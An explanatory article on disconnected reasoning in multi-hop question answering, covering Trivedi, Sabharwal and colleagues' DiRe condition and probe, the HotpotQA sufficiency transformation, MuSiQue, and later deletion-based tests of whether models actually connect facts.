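# Ashish Sabharwal and colleagues on disconnected reasoning in multi-hop question answering and the TeaBReaC dataset

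## What disconnected reasoning is

In multi-hop question answering, a system answers questions that require two or more facts from a body of text, where it needs one fact to find or use another. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The first step, or hop, is to establish that the singer is Thom Yorke; the second is to look up his date of birth. Researchers use such questions to test whether a model combines pieces of information or merely matches the question against one similar-looking sentence. But many multi-hop questions can be answered in easier ways. One is disconnected reasoning, in which the model handles separate parts of the evidence independently, combines the results in some trivial way, and still produces the right output.

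*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (2020), by Harsh Trivedi, Niranjan Balasubramanian, Tushar Khot and Ashish Sabharwal, introduced the term "disconnected reasoning". The same four wrote the 2022 paper on TeaBReaC, a training set meant to discourage this behaviour, and Trivedi is the first author of both. Sabharwal works on machine reasoning and question answering as a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle, and previously held posts at Cornell and IBM Watson, according to AI2's *Ashish Sabharwal* page.

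### HotpotQA and its scores

The 2020 paper uses HotpotQA, a dataset of 112,779 questions. To build it, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked them to write a question that requires both. For most questions, one article links to the other, and the linked entity acts as a bridge, as Yorke does above. The rest are comparison questions, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. The workers also marked the sentences that support the answer.

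In the version that Trivedi and colleagues used, each question comes with ten paragraphs in shuffled order. Two are the supporting facts, which the crowd worker saw. The other eight are distractors, which Yang and colleagues retrieved from Wikipedia because their wording resembled the question's. A distractor with similar wording may not contain a plausible rival answer.

A model must give the answer, usually a phrase copied from the text, and identify the supporting facts. Exact match gives credit only for a perfect output. F1 gives partial credit and is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's output is correct) and recall (how much of the correct output the model produced), here on a scale from 0 to 100. If the correct answer is "Barack Obama" and the model outputs "President Barack Obama", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 80, while the exact match score is zero.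 For supporting facts, F1 is calculated over paragraphs or sentences instead of words. On a sample of 1,000 questions, a crowd worker's answers scored 91.4 F1 against those of other workers. The first baseline model scored about 59 on the test set.

### What researchers knew by 2019

Within a year, two groups had shown that a model could do well on HotpotQA without combining information from two paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) ran BERT, a language model from Google, on each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it could not connect them. They kept the answer from whichever paragraph the model rated most likely to contain one. This model scored 67 F1, when the best published system scored just under 70.

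One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve was set up to protect. A model is meant to use the reserve to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can find the answer there and ignore the reserve. Min and colleagues also cut each question down to five tokens starting at the question word, which removes most of its content, and the single-paragraph model still scored 52 F1. Much of its success therefore came from matching the type of thing the question asks for.

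People can use the same shortcut. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 F1 when the researchers withheld one of the two supporting paragraphs. Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed more than one hop. In 35, the distractors were too weak to compete with the answer, and in 26, the question contained redundant clues, so part of it was enough. Yang and colleagues had estimated that about 6% of questions were answerable from one paragraph. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Min and colleagues took the distractors into account and looked only at bridge questions. On comparison questions that need both paragraphs, their single-paragraph model did little better than chance.

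In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence independently. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for a random pick. Finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it, so the 57% figure probably overstates the method's performance somewhat.

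These experiments are good evidence about the dataset but much weaker evidence about ordinary models. A model that reads all ten paragraphs together could score 70 F1 by connecting facts on most questions, or by doing what the single-paragraph model does with slightly better reading. In the 2020 paper's terms, earlier work had shown that models can cheat but had not established how much they do.

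### The Cold War example

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about which country became independent when the Cold War began. The two supporting facts are that the Cold War began in 1947 and that India gained independence in 1947. A model that reasons as intended finds the Cold War fact, takes the year from it, and uses that year to select the fact about India. It could also start from the independence date and check it against the start of the war. Either way, information from one fact affects the choice or use of the other, which Trivedi and colleagues call connected reasoning.

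A second model searches for any fact about a country gaining independence at some date. The context has only one, so the model returns India without using the year 1947. When it must also identify the supporting facts, it runs two unrelated searches, one for a fact about the Cold War's start and one for a fact about independence, and reports both results. Its answer and supporting facts are all correct, so requiring it to show its evidence does not reveal that it never connected the two facts.

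Whether the shortcut works depends on the context as much as on the question. If the context also includes a paragraph about a country that became independent in 1957, the second model has two candidates and no basis for choosing between them. *MuSiQue*, the next dataset paper by the same four authors (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this with a real HotpotQA item. The question asks for the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, but a model doesn't need to work that out, because the context mentions only one person best known for a satirical novel.

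MuSiQue also includes a calculation that shows why a model can benefit from shortcuts. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then answers a k-step question the intended way with probability at most p^k. If it can also get the last step right without the earlier ones, with probability r, that probability does not fall as k grows. With p = 0.9, the intended route succeeds 81% of the time on two steps and about 66% on four. A shortcut with r = 0.7 is therefore less accurate on the two-step question but more accurate on the four-step one, so adding hops does not by itself make a dataset a better test.

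### The DiRe condition

Trivedi and colleagues define the DiRe condition to detect this behaviour in any model without looking at its inner workings. It applies to a question whose context C contains a set S of at least two supporting facts. The test divides S into two non-empty parts, S₁ and S₂, with each fact in exactly one part. It then runs the model separately on C without S₂ and on C without S₁, leaving the distractors in place both times. The model meets the condition if, for at least one such split, a trivial combination of the two outputs gives the correct output for the original question. The paper then counts the model as doing disconnected reasoning on that question.

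Neither run contains all the supporting facts. The texts of S₁ and S₂ never appear together, so the model cannot carry information from S₁ to S₂ in either run.

"Trivial combination" has a separate definition for each job:

- For answers, each run yields an answer and a confidence score, and the combination keeps the answer with the higher score.
- For supporting facts, each run yields a set of facts, and the combination is the union of the two sets.

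The two facts in the Cold War case can be split in only one way. When the Cold War fact is removed, the shortcut model is left with the only fact about independence and returns India. When the India fact is removed, it returns something else, presumably with less confidence, so India is the more confident answer and the model meets the condition. For the supporting facts, one run returns the India fact and the other returns the Cold War fact, which together make up the full set.

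Because the condition compares outputs, it can err in both directions. It would miss the shortcut model if that model were more confident in its wrong guess. It could also flag a model that properly connects the two facts when it has both, but falls back on India as the best remaining guess when it has only one. The condition therefore shows that a model's separate readings are enough to reproduce the correct output, but not how the model reached that output when given the whole context.

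### Why every split counts

When a question has more than two supporting facts, a model can connect only some of them. MuSiQue has a three-step question about the currency used where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. If the context has only one paragraph about a currency, a model could properly use "Belfast" to get from the first fact to the second but pick out the currency paragraph without using the other two facts, so it would connect only two of the three. The table shows what happens on the support job when a tester removes each side of each split in turn.

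| Split | Facts found with the right side removed | Facts found with the left side removed | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| death, region / currency | death, region | currency | all three |
| death / region, currency | death | currency | region missing |
| region / death, currency | none | death, currency | region missing |

Only the first split reveals the model's disconnected reasoning. The other two separate the death fact from the region fact, the one link the model makes, so its performance drops and it appears to connect all the facts. The second split, but not the first, would detect a different model that connects the region to the currency and finds the death fact independently. A tester cannot know beforehand which link a model will skip, so the condition covers every split, and success on any one of them is enough to show disconnected reasoning.

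There are 2^(n-1) - 1 ways to split n facts into two nonempty groups. Assigning each fact to one of two sides gives 2^n arrangements, but two of these leave a side empty, and the remaining 2^n - 2 count each split twice because swapping the sides changes nothing. Two facts allow one split, three allow three, and four allow seven. The condition requires success on only one split, so extra splits can raise the amount of disconnected reasoning that a tester finds on a question but never lower it, and some of the successes on questions with many facts may be luck.

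### Other ways to miss the point of a question

Disconnected reasoning is easy to confuse with recall. A language model may have learned the answer during training and need no paragraphs. In a closed-book test in *Hi-Q* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 39.7 F1 on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and 21.7 on MuSiQue questions. A model that recalls "India" will return it whichever fact a tester removes, so it meets the DiRe condition for answers without using either fact. It would still fail on support, because knowing the answer does not identify which two of the ten paragraphs to pick.

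Trivedi and colleagues concede a harder case, in which a model may have learned in training that the Cold War began in 1947. If the paragraph giving that date is removed, the model can still supply the year itself and use it to select India. The condition counts this as disconnected reasoning, even though the model has connected two facts, one of them from memory. This was a modest worry for the models of 2020, but it is a bigger one for current models, which have far more stored knowledge.

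In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) examined the separate question of how much recall matters. They replaced the real people, places and dates in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones and kept the questions' structure. All nine models did worse on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names. But when the models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the answer from the real one. Familiar material evidently helps in some way other than letting models retrieve a stored answer, though replacing every name may also remove the cue that would prompt retrieval.

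Disconnected reasoning also differs from guessing the answer from the question alone, because it involves reading the evidence. Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a ten-option multiple-choice test and trained a model that saw only the question and the options. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% for a model that also read the paragraphs. Often few of the options are the right type of answer. In the 2021 paper, Trivedi and colleagues distinguish these shortcuts by testing a question-only model and a one-paragraph model separately, alongside the score based on the DiRe condition.

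Models can also fail by connecting the wrong facts. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, rewrote MuSiQue questions so that the context contains complete chains of facts leading to wrong answers. In their example, a man's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the manuscripts are in different museums. A model that follows the nephew instead of the son connects every step but names the wrong museum. Between 64% and 70% of the wrong answers from three current models were the endpoints of such false chains. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related failure, the "compositionality gap", in which a model answers each single-step question correctly but fails on the question that joins them. Ordinary scoring detects both failures because they produce wrong answers, but it misses disconnected reasoning, which produces right answers and so needs a special test.

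Trivedi and colleagues claim only that the condition captures one way a model can fail to combine facts meaningfully. They consider "meaningfully" partly subjective and require only that at least one supporting fact affect how the model selects or uses the others. A model can meet this requirement and still combine the facts poorly.

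## How much of a model's score needs no connection between facts

The DiRe condition applies to one question at a time, so Trivedi and colleagues built the DiRe probe to turn it into a score. The probe is a set of reduced contexts that a program generates from the supporting-fact labels. They used it to estimate that only about a quarter of the HotpotQA score of one of the stronger models of the time came from connecting facts. The reliability of that estimate depends on what a model does when evidence is missing.

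### Scoring the probe

For a question with two supporting facts, f₁ and f₂, in a context of ten paragraphs, the probe creates two contexts of nine paragraphs, one without f₁ and one without f₂. The model processes each separately. The tester combines the two outputs as in the DiRe condition, keeping the more confident answer and pooling the supporting facts, and then calculates F1. If a question has more than two supporting facts, the tester repeats this for every split of those facts into two groups and keeps the best score.

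Each question now has an ordinary score s, from the full context, and a probe score p. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the smaller of the two, min(s, p), to disconnected reasoning and the rest of s, s − min(s, p), to connected reasoning, which they call "multifact reasoning".

Suppose a model takes a four-question test that starts with the Cold War question. Without the Cold War paragraph, it answers "India" with confidence 0.8. Without the India paragraph, it answers "Korea" with confidence 0.3. The tester keeps "India" because it has the higher confidence, and that answer is correct, so the probe score for this question is 100. The other rows are also made up.

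| Question | Ordinary F1 | Probe F1 | Smaller of the two | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 35 | 35 |

Disconnected reasoning could account for 35 of this model's 70 points. Taking the minimum question by question matters because subtracting the average probe score from the average ordinary score would leave 10 points for connected reasoning instead of 35. The model's lucky success in the probe on question 4, which it got wrong in the ordinary test, would cancel points it earned on question 2.

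Researchers can use the same reduced contexts to test a dataset instead of a model. To test a model, they train it on the ordinary dataset, run it on the probe and do the calculation above. To test a dataset, they train the strongest available model on the probe itself, so that it learns whatever tricks work on incomplete contexts. That model's score on the probe, with no minimum taken, is the dataset's DiRe score.

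### XLNet and the recurrent network

Trivedi and colleagues tested two models on HotpotQA. One was XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019 that could read all ten paragraphs at once. The other was their own version of the baseline published with HotpotQA in 2018, a much simpler recurrent network that processes text word by word.

XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on answers and the recurrent network scored 60.2. The probe could not reproduce 17.5 of XLNet's points, roughly the same number as for the recurrent network. Almost all of XLNet's improvement was therefore in points that disconnected reasoning could reproduce. When a model had to give both the answer and the supporting paragraphs, XLNet's F1 was 14 points higher, but the part the probe could not reproduce was only 3 points higher.

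Neither model had trained on contexts with missing evidence, so they might have failed on the probe because the input was unfamiliar. That would have made them seem to rely less on disconnected reasoning than they did. To check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the probe with no extra training, after fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on 1% of the probe, and after fine-tuning on 5%. The results barely differed, and the published figures are averages of the three runs.

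To test the dataset, Sabharwal and colleagues trained XLNet entirely on the probe. It reached 59.8 F1 on answers, 91.2 on finding the supporting paragraphs, and 75.7 on finding the supporting sentences. A model could thus identify most of the evidence without seeing the two supporting paragraphs together.

As a further check, Sabharwal and colleagues trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot connect information across paragraphs. Its ordinary and probe scores were nearly the same, as they should be if the probe works. This shows that the probe flags a model that cannot connect facts, but not that it would not also flag a model that can. Checking that would require a model known to connect facts, and they tested none.

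The single-paragraph model's ordinary answer score was 67.4 F1. This is higher than the 59.8 that Trivedi and colleagues describe as an upper estimate of how far a model can cheat on HotpotQA, so 59.8 is better read as how far one model learned to cheat. The single-paragraph score is also only 4.5 points below that of the full XLNet. This is probably the paper's best evidence that HotpotQA rarely forces a model to connect facts, because nobody has to infer how the single-paragraph model works.

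### Guessing from part of the evidence

The claim about XLNet itself is harder to establish. XLNet had to answer every question, either with a phrase from the text or with yes or no. This raises the risk of the false alarm described earlier, in which a model connects the two facts when it has both but guesses well when it has only one.

The graduate students tested by Min and colleagues lost only 5 F1 points when they had to do without one of the two supporting paragraphs. The probe's calculation could have attributed nearly all of their score to disconnected reasoning, even though graduate students can connect two paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote about their altered dataset that a model may behave differently when given part of a context than when given all of it.

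Models also differ in how readily they guess. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), language models answered a large share of questions correctly from contexts that lacked enough information, but they also often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained. On such contexts, Claude abstained more often than Gemini and GPT and answered fewer questions correctly. On the DiRe probe, a model that abstains more would appear to do more connected reasoning than one that guesses, even if both process complete contexts in the same way.

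This weakens the finding about progress too. If the recurrent network can answer a question only with both facts, while XLNet can answer it with both or guess it from one, the recurrent network gets 100 points for connected reasoning on that question and XLNet gets none. A model that reads better usually guesses better too, so XLNet could have improved at connecting facts without its connected score rising much. The flat result is consistent with a lack of progress but doesn't prove it.

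### Facts the model already knows

A model can also supply missing information from memory, and Trivedi and colleagues concede that the probe then penalises it unfairly. They suggest that asking the model whether the evidence is sufficient, as in their altered dataset, reduces the problem.

Stronger models can answer more questions from memory. In *Hi-Q*, GPT-5 scored 37.6 F1 on MuSiQue questions with no passages, compared with 21.7 for GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-5 rewrote search queries for later steps, it often supplied linking entities that no search had returned. *GRASP* (2026), a study of search methods, accounts for memorized answers by giving almost no weight to questions the model can answer unaided.

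Other tests found much less recall. In *ROZA Graphs* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered none of 50 MuSiQue questions correctly without passages. The sample is small, but a model with a true success rate much above 6% would probably have answered at least one correctly, and GPT-5 gave an exactly correct answer 25% of the time. The gap may be due to the model's size or to the instructions, since a model that is free to decline will seem to remember less than one that has to answer.

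A model that answers from memory may not have connected any facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) asked models two-step questions without any context, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" only because the actress's name often appears near those words. On questions selected to exclude such shortcuts, the models combined remembered facts without writing out the steps only about a third as well. GPT-4o did so on 7.6% of the questions whose separate facts it knew, compared with 92.8% when it wrote out its steps. If a model still gives the same answer after a supporting fact is removed, it may therefore have reasoned with a remembered fact or relied on an association, and the probe cannot distinguish the two.

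### Removing one step at a time

Tao and colleagues, at Tencent and Peking University, ran a different deletion test in 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They start with the questions that a model answers correctly from the full context. For each one they delete the evidence for a single step, ask the question again, put the evidence back and move on to the next step. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is the share of deletions that cost the model the correct answer:

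BNR = average over correctly answered questions of (deletions that lose the answer ÷ deletions tried)

If one of three deletions loses the answer to a three-step question, that question contributes 33%. Averaging within each question first keeps long questions from counting for more than short ones.

The audit covered 790 questions from MuSiQue, which Trivedi and colleagues designed to resist shortcuts, and 300 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another dataset drawn from Wikipedia. As a control, Tao and colleagues also deleted a similar amount of background text. The table gives the means for the three models, in percent.

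| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, background deleted | Accuracy, one step's evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |

Deleting background text made almost no difference, so the models were not just reacting to a shorter context. But most correct answers stayed correct without evidence that the annotators had marked as necessary. BNR was higher, at 43.5% and 48.9%, on two datasets to which other researchers had added false chains of facts.

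BNR and the DiRe score are calculated differently. The DiRe calculation pairs up reduced contexts, keeps the more confident answer and covers all questions. BNR evaluates each deletion separately and covers only questions that the model got right. A high BNR is a good sign about a dataset, unlike a high DiRe score, but the two are not complements. The BNR of 16.6 on HotpotQA therefore doesn't mean that 83.4% of the models' success came from disconnected reasoning, or that they did slightly worse than XLNet, with its three-quarters.

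The Cold War shortcut shows how much BNR and the DiRe calculation can differ. A model that looks only for a newly independent country still answers "India" when the Cold War paragraph is removed, but not when the India paragraph is removed. Its BNR on that question is 50%, yet its entire score counts as disconnected reasoning under the DiRe calculation, provided the model is more confident in "India" than in its other answer.

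A model that always took the answer from one of two supporting facts, ignored the other and had no help from memory or luck would have a BNR of 50% on two-step questions. The same strategy would give about 41% on the MuSiQue sample, which mixes two-, three- and four-step questions. All three results in the table are well below these figures. On HotpotQA, even if every lost answer came from deleting the same one of the two facts, the models would have lost the answer only a third of the time when that fact was deleted. So finding the answer paragraph and skipping the other one cannot fully explain the low rates. The models must often have recovered answers after the marked evidence for them was deleted.

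Memory and lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions are two likely reasons. Text left in the article may be a third, at least on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Tao and colleagues deleted only the marked sentences. On MuSiQue they deleted the whole paragraph.

The handling of abstention also affects BNR. The models were instructed to give only the answer and had no way to say that the evidence was insufficient, which encourages guessing and lowers BNR. If a model refused anyway, the language model that graded the answers was instructed to mark it wrong, which raises BNR. But a refusal after a deletion is weak evidence that the model would have connected the facts, because a model can notice a gap without following the chain of facts. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on surface features such as length and word overlap with the question. It scored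 0.92 at ranking an intact set of passages above one with a step removed, where 0.5 is chance.

### When models have to connect facts

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions so that memory and one-sided searches would fail. They gave the people, works and places in each chain invented names, which a model cannot have learned about in training. They also split some facts across two sentences. For example, one sentence lists a manuscript under entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue, and another gives the museum for entry E7. For every step, they added at least one complete rival chain leading to a wrong answer, like the nephew's manuscript described earlier.

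Mean BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the three models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly. The rise was about as large on questions that a model got right in both versions, so it did not come from easy questions dropping out of the calculation. Deleting background text left about 90% of correct answers intact, while deleting evidence left about 6%. Human reviewers accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions.

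The high BNR is partly a result of the test's design. Once the evidence for a step is removed, a rival chain may still lead to a complete but wrong answer, so guesses tend to fail. Accuracy on full contexts is better evidence of the models' ability. A two-step question has at least two rival chains, and if their endpoints differ, a model that picked an endpoint at random would be right at most a third of the time. The three models did far better, which is hard to explain unless they usually followed the right relation from one fact to the next.

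A smaller experiment on 73 of the questions made the changes in two steps. Using invented names and split facts, but no rival chains, raised mean BNR from 23.3% to 57.9% and lowered accuracy only from 94.9% to 93.0%. The models had evidently been using memory or spare evidence that they didn't need. Adding the rival chains then raised BNR to 91.3% and lowered accuracy to 82.8%. A low BNR on the original questions therefore mostly shows that those questions don't require models to connect facts, and it is weak evidence about whether current models can.

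Older models did much worse. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 17.8% on the 353 questions that it attempted in both versions. Current models also have difficulty when the text is long enough. On 216 rebuilt questions with prompts of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens, accuracy for 16 models ranged from 26.1% to 82.6%, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that BNR does not show what happens inside a model. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of studies that have looked inside models, describes an experiment in which pretrained models faced with distractors guessed based on surface plausibility, while fine-tuning could switch them to retrieving the intermediate entity first.

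Finding the evidence may be a bigger obstacle than combining it. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) hid two needed documents among 16 distractors and found that accuracy dropped towards the level of the worse-placed document. Telling the models which two documents to use raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 5 to 11 points when both were in the last third of the context, though this also removed the need to search. In "thinking" mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, the small model Qwen3-8B combined the scattered evidence about as well as when it had only the two needed documents, although distractors still lowered its accuracy somewhat on MuSiQue.

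## Changing datasets so that shortcuts fail

When a supporting fact is removed from the context, a model that connects facts should treat the remaining ones differently, whereas a model that handles each fact separately has no basis for doing so. Trivedi and colleagues used this difference to alter HotpotQA so that disconnected reasoning scores lower. The altered dataset relies on a test they call contrastive support sufficiency, in which the model must distinguish contexts that contain all the supporting facts from near-copies that lack some.

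Suppose the Cold War paragraph is missing, but the context has a distractor about another war, which began in 1950. The shortcut model still returns India, and when it has to name a second supporting fact, it picks the other war as the next best match. A model that compares the dates would classify the question as unanswerable from the context, because independence in 1947 does not fit a war that began in 1950.

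### Three versions of each question

For a question with two supporting facts, f₁ and f₂, a program makes three contexts:

- the original without f₁, labelled insufficient
- the original without f₂, labelled insufficient
- the original without one randomly chosen distractor, labelled sufficient

In HotpotQA, each of the two insufficient contexts has nine paragraphs. The sufficient context omits one distractor so that the model can't identify it by its length. The model labels each context as sufficient or insufficient and also answers the question from the sufficient one. If all three labels are right, it gets its usual F1 for that answer; otherwise it gets zero.

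A model that always outputs "sufficient" gets one of the three labels right, and one that always outputs "insufficient" gets two right, but both score zero. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The test is stricter for questions with more supporting facts, because the program removes every possible group of facts except the full set. That makes 2^n - 1 contexts for n facts, or seven for three facts and fifteen for four.

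The sufficiency labels also make stored knowledge less useful. If a model supplies a missing fact from memory and therefore labels an incomplete context sufficient, it gets no credit for the question.

### What cheating can still earn

To find the DiRe score of the altered dataset, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on contexts that never contained both supporting facts. The model learned to label whether a context contained one of them or neither, and it got credit for an answer only if it labelled the whole group of contexts correctly. Its answer score was 40.7, down from 59.8 on the original HotpotQA. Scores on the other measures, which include finding the supporting facts, fell by 12 to 26 points.

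This 19-point drop is in the score a model can get through disconnected reasoning, not in ordinary accuracy, and it doesn't mean that XLNet got better at connecting facts. Ordinary scores also fell, and the recurrent network's fell more than XLNet's. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the larger fall to the recurrent network's heavier reliance on disconnected reasoning.

The single-paragraph version of XLNet fell from 67.4 to 44.1. Since that model cannot connect paragraphs, it had earned all the points it lost without connecting them. But 44.1 is still above the DiRe score of 40.7, so the DiRe score again underestimates what a disconnected model can get.

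Yichen Jiang and Mohit Bansal had proposed another remedy in 2019, which adds distractors designed to mislead a model that reads one paragraph at a time. Trivedi and colleagues compared the two remedies on a stricter measure that requires both the answer and the supporting sentences. The DiRe score was 47 with the adversarial distractors, 36 with the transformation and 33 with both, so the transformation took 14 points off the score left by the distractors, which took only 3 off the score left by the transformation. The comparison somewhat favours the transformation, because its scoring also requires correct sufficiency labels, and an extra requirement can only lower a score.

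In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2023) changed the training rather than the dataset. They estimated how much disconnected reasoning contributes to a model's prediction and separated that part out.

### Is the altered test merely harder?

Requiring a model to get three things right instead of one makes any test harder. As a control, Trivedi and colleagues made three harmless copies of each question, each missing a different distractor, and required the correct output on all three. XLNet's exact match scores barely fell, but they fell by about 18 points on the real transformation. The grouping therefore doesn't explain the larger drop by itself. The control can't show much more than that, because a model that answers one harmless copy correctly will nearly always answer the other two correctly.

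Wrong labels are another possible cause. If a distractor contains the same information as the missing fact, the context is still sufficient, and a system that correctly says so loses credit. For example, one HotpotQA question asks whether Greg Costikyan had the same profession as John Dolmayan. Dolmayan's paragraph identifies him as a drummer, but so does a paragraph about his band, System of a Down. Crowd workers checked one random distractor for each of 115 questions and found such a substitute in only 2 (1.7%).

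Each question has eight distractors, so substitutes are more common per question than that figure suggests. Trivedi and colleagues assume that someone faced with k substitutes picks the officially marked paragraph with probability 1/(k+1). That person would have earned the point on the original test with that probability and always misses it on the altered one. If each distractor is a substitute with probability 0.017, the expected loss is:

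Σ P(k) × 1/(k+1) = 0.063, summed over k = 1 to 8

That is about 6 points, a third of the drop observed in models. But the estimate rests on only two cases out of 115. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 6%, and at 6% the same formula gives a loss of about 18 points, as large as the observed drop. The central estimate supports their interpretation, but a larger sample, or having people take the altered test, would have given stronger evidence.

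### Counting facts without connecting them

A model can still cheat by detecting each supporting fact separately and counting them. The single-paragraph model processes each paragraph alone, classifies it as supporting or not, and labels the context sufficient if it marks more than one as supporting.

On the Cold War question, such a model would find one paragraph about the start of the war and one about independence, count two, and output "sufficient". With either paragraph removed, it would count one and output "insufficient". It would get all three labels right without comparing the dates. This shortcut fails if the context includes a convincing substitute for the missing fact, such as the war that began in 1950. But the transformation adds no distractors, so its difficulty depends on those already in the dataset. In HotpotQA many distractors are weak, as Min and colleagues had found by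 hand.

### Building questions from single steps

For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues therefore chose the questions and distractors themselves. They started from single-step questions in five existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and another question asks who succeeded Sam Nujoma. Together they make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", with the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. They chained these pairs into questions of up to four steps, which crowd workers then put into natural English.

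A pair is useful only if a model needs the earlier answer to get the later one. The MuSiQue condition states this in terms of a strong trained model M, a context C, and steps q₁, q₂ and so on with answers a₁, a₂ and so on:

- For every step qᵢ that uses an earlier answer aⱼ, M fails to find aᵢ from C when aⱼ is blanked out of qᵢ.
- For every step qᵢ, M fails to find aᵢ when it has no context at all.

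In the Namibian example, M would have to answer "Who succeeded [blank]?" If the context mentioned only one successor to anybody, M would still find Pohamba, and the pair would fail. The requirement about missing context guards against M answering from memory.

The condition follows from the probability argument described earlier. A shortcut to the last step must succeed less often than working through all the steps, or training rewards the shortcut. This limit on the shortcut's success rate falls quickly for weaker models. If a model gets each step right 75% of the time, the limit for four steps is about 32%.

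The paper's results fit this pattern well. A system that splits the question into steps and answers them in order scored 57.9 F1 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step ones and 28.1 on four-step ones, roughly what we would expect if it got each step right three-quarters of the time. Another model, which reads the whole context and answers directly, scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. A last-step shortcut would produce a flat score like this, though the score doesn't prove that the model took one. On four-step questions, the direct model beat the step-by-step system by about 14 points, so a model may well still score higher on the longest questions by taking shortcuts.

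### How well the filter worked

Trivedi and colleagues used Longformer, a language model for long texts, as M and tested it only on questions it had not trained on. Only 26.5% of the later-step questions passed. The filter was looser than the formal condition because it allowed some partially correct answers and applied the no-context test only to first steps. When they repeated the check with models trained on the finished dataset, 79.0% of the later steps passed, and about a fifth could still be answered without the earlier answer.

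Skipping this filter would have raised the score of a model that reads only one paragraph from 32.0 to 59.2 F1. Two other precautions mattered at least as much:

- **Separate training and test material.** The authors let no single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph appear in both the training set and the test set. With an ordinary random split, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1.
- **Harder distractors.** Each context has 20 paragraphs, and the distractors are paragraphs that support other questions. When the authors took distractors from Wikipedia at large, a model that never saw the question could still identify the supporting paragraphs with 66.4 F1. With the harder distractors it scored zero.

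The table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. All figures are F1, and the models had 20,000 training questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | DiRe score, answers | DiRe score, supporting paragraphs | One-paragraph model, answers | People, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.8 | 93.0 | 64.8 | 84.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 63.4 | 98.5 | 60.1 | 83.2 |
| MuSiQue | 37.8 | 63.4 | 32.0 | 78.0 |

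HotpotQA's DiRe score of 68.8 is higher than the 59.8 in the 2020 paper because it was measured with a different, stronger model. A DiRe score depends on which model is used to exploit the shortcuts, so only scores from the same model are comparable.

MuSiQue's low DiRe score also needs careful interpretation. The model behind these DiRe scores got ordinary F1 scores of 47.3 on MuSiQue and 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and its DiRe score is about 80% of its ordinary score on both. By that measure, MuSiQue is simply harder for the model, and disconnected reasoning accounts for as large a share of its performance as on 2WikiMultiHopQA. But people find MuSiQue only slightly harder than the other two datasets. Disconnected reasoning gets a model about three-quarters of the way to the human score on 2WikiMultiHopQA and less than half of the way on MuSiQue, so reaching the human score on MuSiQue requires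 far more improvement by other means.

The condition also depends on the model M. A later model may answer questions that Longformer could not, because it has more stored knowledge or is better at judging which answers are plausible. That probably explains much of the low BNR that Tao and colleagues found for current models on MuSiQue.

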